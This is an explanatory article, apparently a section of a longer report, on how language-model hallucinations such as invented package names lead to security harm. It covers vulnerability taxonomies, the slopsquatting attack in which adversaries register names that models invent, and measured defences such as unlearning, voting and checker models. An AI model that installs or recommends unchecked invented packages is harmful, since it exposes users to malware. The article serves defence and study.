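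MITRE warns against assigning *CWE-1426* to real vulnerabilities, but GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three CVE records that cite it. One is for a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature. Since the entry covers any unchecked output, these records do not necessarily involve a hallucination.

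MITRE does allow another entry, CWE-1434, for products that run a model with unsafe settings, such as too much randomness. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025) reproduces the entry, which cites Spracklen and colleagues' study of invented packages. When MITRE added the entry in September 2025, it knew of no clear example among CVE records, though it noted that reports may describe the damage without identifying the settings as the cause.

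CWE-1434 covers only part of the problem. Too much randomness can produce more errors, but attackers benefit most from invented names that recur. Reducing the randomness did not stop invented names from appearing in Spracklen and colleagues' study or in Unit 42's, so a company could choose cautious settings and still get the same invented name every time.

MITRE's ATLAS describes the attack from the attacker's side, with one entry for discovering hallucinations and another, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, for exploiting them. The second covers an adversary who creates "a software package, website, or email address" that a model has invented. It is the most precise official description of the first route from error to harm, and the only one of these categories that requires both a model to invent something and an attacker to act on it. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, labels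 the technique "demonstrated" and illustrates it with a research exercise from 2024, not a criminal attack.

NIST has no category that combines confabulation with information security. Its generative AI profile lists them as separate risks, and the second includes an "increased attack surface for targeted cyberattacks". NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals and knowledge, so an error that nobody provoked doesn't fit easily into it. An organisation using both documents has to make the connection itself. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, has done so in its draft requirements by listing "hallucinated package squatting" under confabulation. ATLAS classifies the same attack by the adversary's actions rather than the model's error.

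## Which defences have been shown to work?

Researchers have measured the effects of most defences that change a model or check its output. Advice on permissions, confirmations and backups comes from long-standing security practice, and the evidence that it helps with agents is from accidents, not experiments.

| Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training a model to abstain | Comparisons between finished models |
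| Unlearning invented package names | Controlled tests on two small models |
| Self-correction | Controlled tests on small models, with mixed results |
| Voting among repeated answers | One error-free run of a million steps on a puzzle |
| A second model as checker | Controlled tests, which found many shared errors |
| Checking that a package exists | Small tests, in which wrong packages passed |
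| Names blocked by a registry | One registry's count for one list of names |
| Approved lists and waiting periods | Recommended, not measured against invented names |
| Least privilege, confirmation, backups, provenance records | Recommended, with some support from accidents |

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain by deducting points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues propose. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from comparing finished models, which also differ in many other ways.

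On a multilingual test of facts, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false answer to only one question in eight, but it gave no answer to more than half. About 27% of the answers it did give were wrong, so an answer from a cautious model isn't necessarily reliable.

Churilov's package study has a similar pattern. GPT-5.4-mini, which often gave no usable code, had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package but the highest share of invented packages among those it named.

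When a model abstains, the pipeline also has to pass the question to a person or a reliable database. Otherwise, a payment will stop when an accounts agent doesn't know the supplier's new account number.

### Unlearning invented names

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model less likely to produce particular outputs. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, applied it to Python package names. They had a model write code for 20 tasks, compared the packages it named with a saved copy of PyPI's list, and trained the model on its own answers. The training made invented names less likely and valid ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. When a prompt stopped producing invented names, the model reworded it and training continued. Without the rewording, the rate of invented names stayed above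 10%.

The coding scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Model | Invented packages, before | Invented packages, after | Coding score, before | Coding score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

This reduces programming ability far less than the retraining in the 2024 study did. However, the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training tasks, so the results show that the effect survives a change of wording but provide little evidence about new tasks.

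The method reinforces any invented name that an attacker has already registered, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues advise using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. Few of the names in Churilov's study had been registered, so the problem should be rare, but it affects exactly the names that attackers already hold.

This kind of unlearning also needs an authoritative list of correct answers. Package registries provide one for package names, but no public list records whether two suppliers are the same business.

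### Asking a model to check itself

In 2023 Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *LLM Ghostbusters* cites their work to support the claim that self-criticism fails when a model is confidently wrong. A model reviewing its own answer has no new information, so it may well miss its mistake.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on eight small open models. The models recommended packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages, then criticised and revised their lists up to five times. On average, the share of invented packages fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Turning off random token selection, without self-correction, also reduced it to 25.6%.

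Individual models differed widely from the average. For Python, self-correction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. None of the eight models has more than about 8 billion parameters, so much larger models may do better. They can still miss problems they failed to account for at first, as Kimi-K3 did when it wrote an unsafe file-import service.

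Outside evidence helped more. When Djire and colleagues added entries from the package registry to the prompt, the average rate fell to 18.1%. This fits the results for agents that searched before fetching a project and for gates that compared figures with the true ones. But for JavaScript, the registry entries made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the npm index or the way their software searched it was the cause.

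### Voting on every step

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and accept an answer only once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the swapped version has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the vote chooses the right answer with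 probability

P(step right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is then about 99.9%, compared with 0.004% without voting.

| Lead required | Average votes per step | No errors in 1,000 steps | No errors in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | 0.004% | practically 0% |
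| 2 | 2.0 | 90.3% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99.999% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so voting takes relatively little extra computation even for very long tasks. In this example, its main drawback is that it requires three or four times as many model calls.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for one move per call, giving it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were more likely to be wrong. About one in 1,000 of the remaining answers was wrong, and a lead of three votes was enough.

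An ordinary program could solve this puzzle almost instantly, and every step has one right answer, so software can compare answers exactly. The experiment is good evidence that voting removes random slips when a model follows a known procedure, but much weaker evidence about office work. Two agents rarely write the same paragraph about a company's costs, so voting on one would require another model to decide which versions agree.

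### Errors that models share

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every step. Suppose a model instead gets 990 of 1,000 steps right every time and the other ten wrong every time. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it will fail the task no matter how many times it votes, because every vote on those ten steps will be wrong.

Many invented package names recur every time the same prompt is run. Even in the puzzle, the model's first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task, and they suggest rewording the question between votes.

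The votes can instead come from different models, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 350 models, and that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

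Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is φ, the panel is worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as correct.

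Legal questions with set answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

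Voting among models cannot recover the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have scored 94.8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so the real limit may be a little higher. Estimates from how often pairs of models fail together put the shared failure rate at only about 2.3%, which suggests that testing models two at a time underestimates how often a large group fails together.

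### A second model as checker

Shared errors also limit what a second model can catch when it checks the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

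If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will pass both. That share rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26, the average for models from different families. Halving each model's error rate would reduce the share to 4.2% even at the higher correlation, so the checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from another developer.

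In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families did not consistently reduce how often both accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the models' judgements, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. Both methods read the judgements from the models' internal activity, not their written answers.

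A company can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both that Norwell Paper and Norwell Packaging are the same business and that they are different businesses must be wrong about one of them. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one will pass this test, and the researchers found that many shared errors were like this.

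### Controlling what gets installed

Checking that a package exists stops only unregistered names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a program that checks whether an existing package looks suspicious. They tested it on code from two Llama models, switching to the larger one when the smaller one kept failing. The system flagged 179 package mentions, half of which were names that already existed on PyPI.

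Attackers had not necessarily registered half of the names. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the examples and found old packages, some with quite different purposes. One formats tables as plain text and was last released in 2012, whereas the programmer probably wanted to extract tables from PDF files. Another 36 of the 90 mentions were the name that programs use to import Pillow, an image library. Many of these probably came from correct import lines, the same problem that inflated Churilov's early figures. An agent that used such a name in an install command would still get the wrong package, and the package would pass an existence check.

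An existence check can also raise false alarms. Schipper searched a month of records from personal coding agents and found 34 different package names in their install commands. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a program Schipper had written but never published. One developer's records can't establish a general rate, but here the check would have caught no invented package names and blocked a legitimate program.

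Raj and Sahu's suspicion test depends mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub. Publishers control both, so the test is probably better at spotting neglected packages than carefully prepared malware. A simple rule with two features worked as well as their trained classifier. The larger Llama model repeated about 84% of the smaller one's failures. Raj and Sahu recommend a replacement model from a different family, but they did not test one, and the results on checkers suggest that changing families alone may not help much.

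An approved list is stricter because the package manager installs only packages the company has already reviewed. An unlisted name fails whether or not an attacker has registered it. The company has to review every new package, and the protection is lost if the reviewer approves a name because a model recommended it.

A waiting period blocks versions that are only a few days old, which gives security companies and other users time to report malware. It also delays urgent security fixes and doesn't stop malware that nobody reports in time. The case for using both measures against invented names is based on this reasoning, not on a controlled comparison.

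Churilov's original shared list gives a rough measure of how many names a registry blocks. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain different spellings as the same name, so outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names on the list. The list had 109 Python names by the study's first count and 121 by its corrected one, so between 62% and 66% were unavailable. Blocking requires nothing of the user, but it can prevent a legitimate developer from using a sensible name, and it works only for names that the registry's rules cover or that somebody has reported.

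### Limiting the damage

OWASP's threat guide recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It also recommends checking that whoever makes a request is allowed to perform the action, so that nobody can use an agent to exceed their own permissions. Such limits would have protected the database at PocketOS.

Permissions on individual tools may not be enough. The guide warns that an agent can combine permitted tools in unexpected ways, such as retrieving sensitive data with one and including it in a reply visible to the user. Least privilege also can't prevent mistakes within the agent's own job. An accounts agent needs permission to change suppliers' bank details, so it can still change them for the wrong supplier.

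Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions can help with such mistakes. In the earlier model of recovery, the agent had a 57% chance of making an irreversible mistake within 1,000 steps. A confirmation step that stopped half of these mistakes would reduce the chance to about 35%, and one that stopped nine in ten would reduce it to about 9%.

Nobody has measured what share of mistaken actions a real confirmation step stops, and automation bias will lower that share. At DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev approved the deletion himself. A confirmation request that names the live database and says how many records it holds makes the person more likely to notice the mistake than one that shows only the command. People also stay more attentive when they are asked rarely.

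Backups help even when everyone has approved the wrong action, unless the same action deletes them too, as it did with Grigorev's. The agent's credentials should therefore give it no control over the backups, and somebody should practise restoring them before an accident. A delay before deletion becomes final, like Railway's, also makes it possible to recover data. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can recover a payment or an email that has already gone out.

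Provenance records show where each piece of information came from and which later entries relied on it. Suppose the agent notes that Norwell Packaging is the old name of Norwell Paper, and the note links to the letter it came from. A bookkeeper could then see that this claim isn't in the letter and find every payment that relied on the note. The surrounding software should create these links when the agent reads a file or saves a note, because a model that writes its own links can invent a source, just as it invented the name change.
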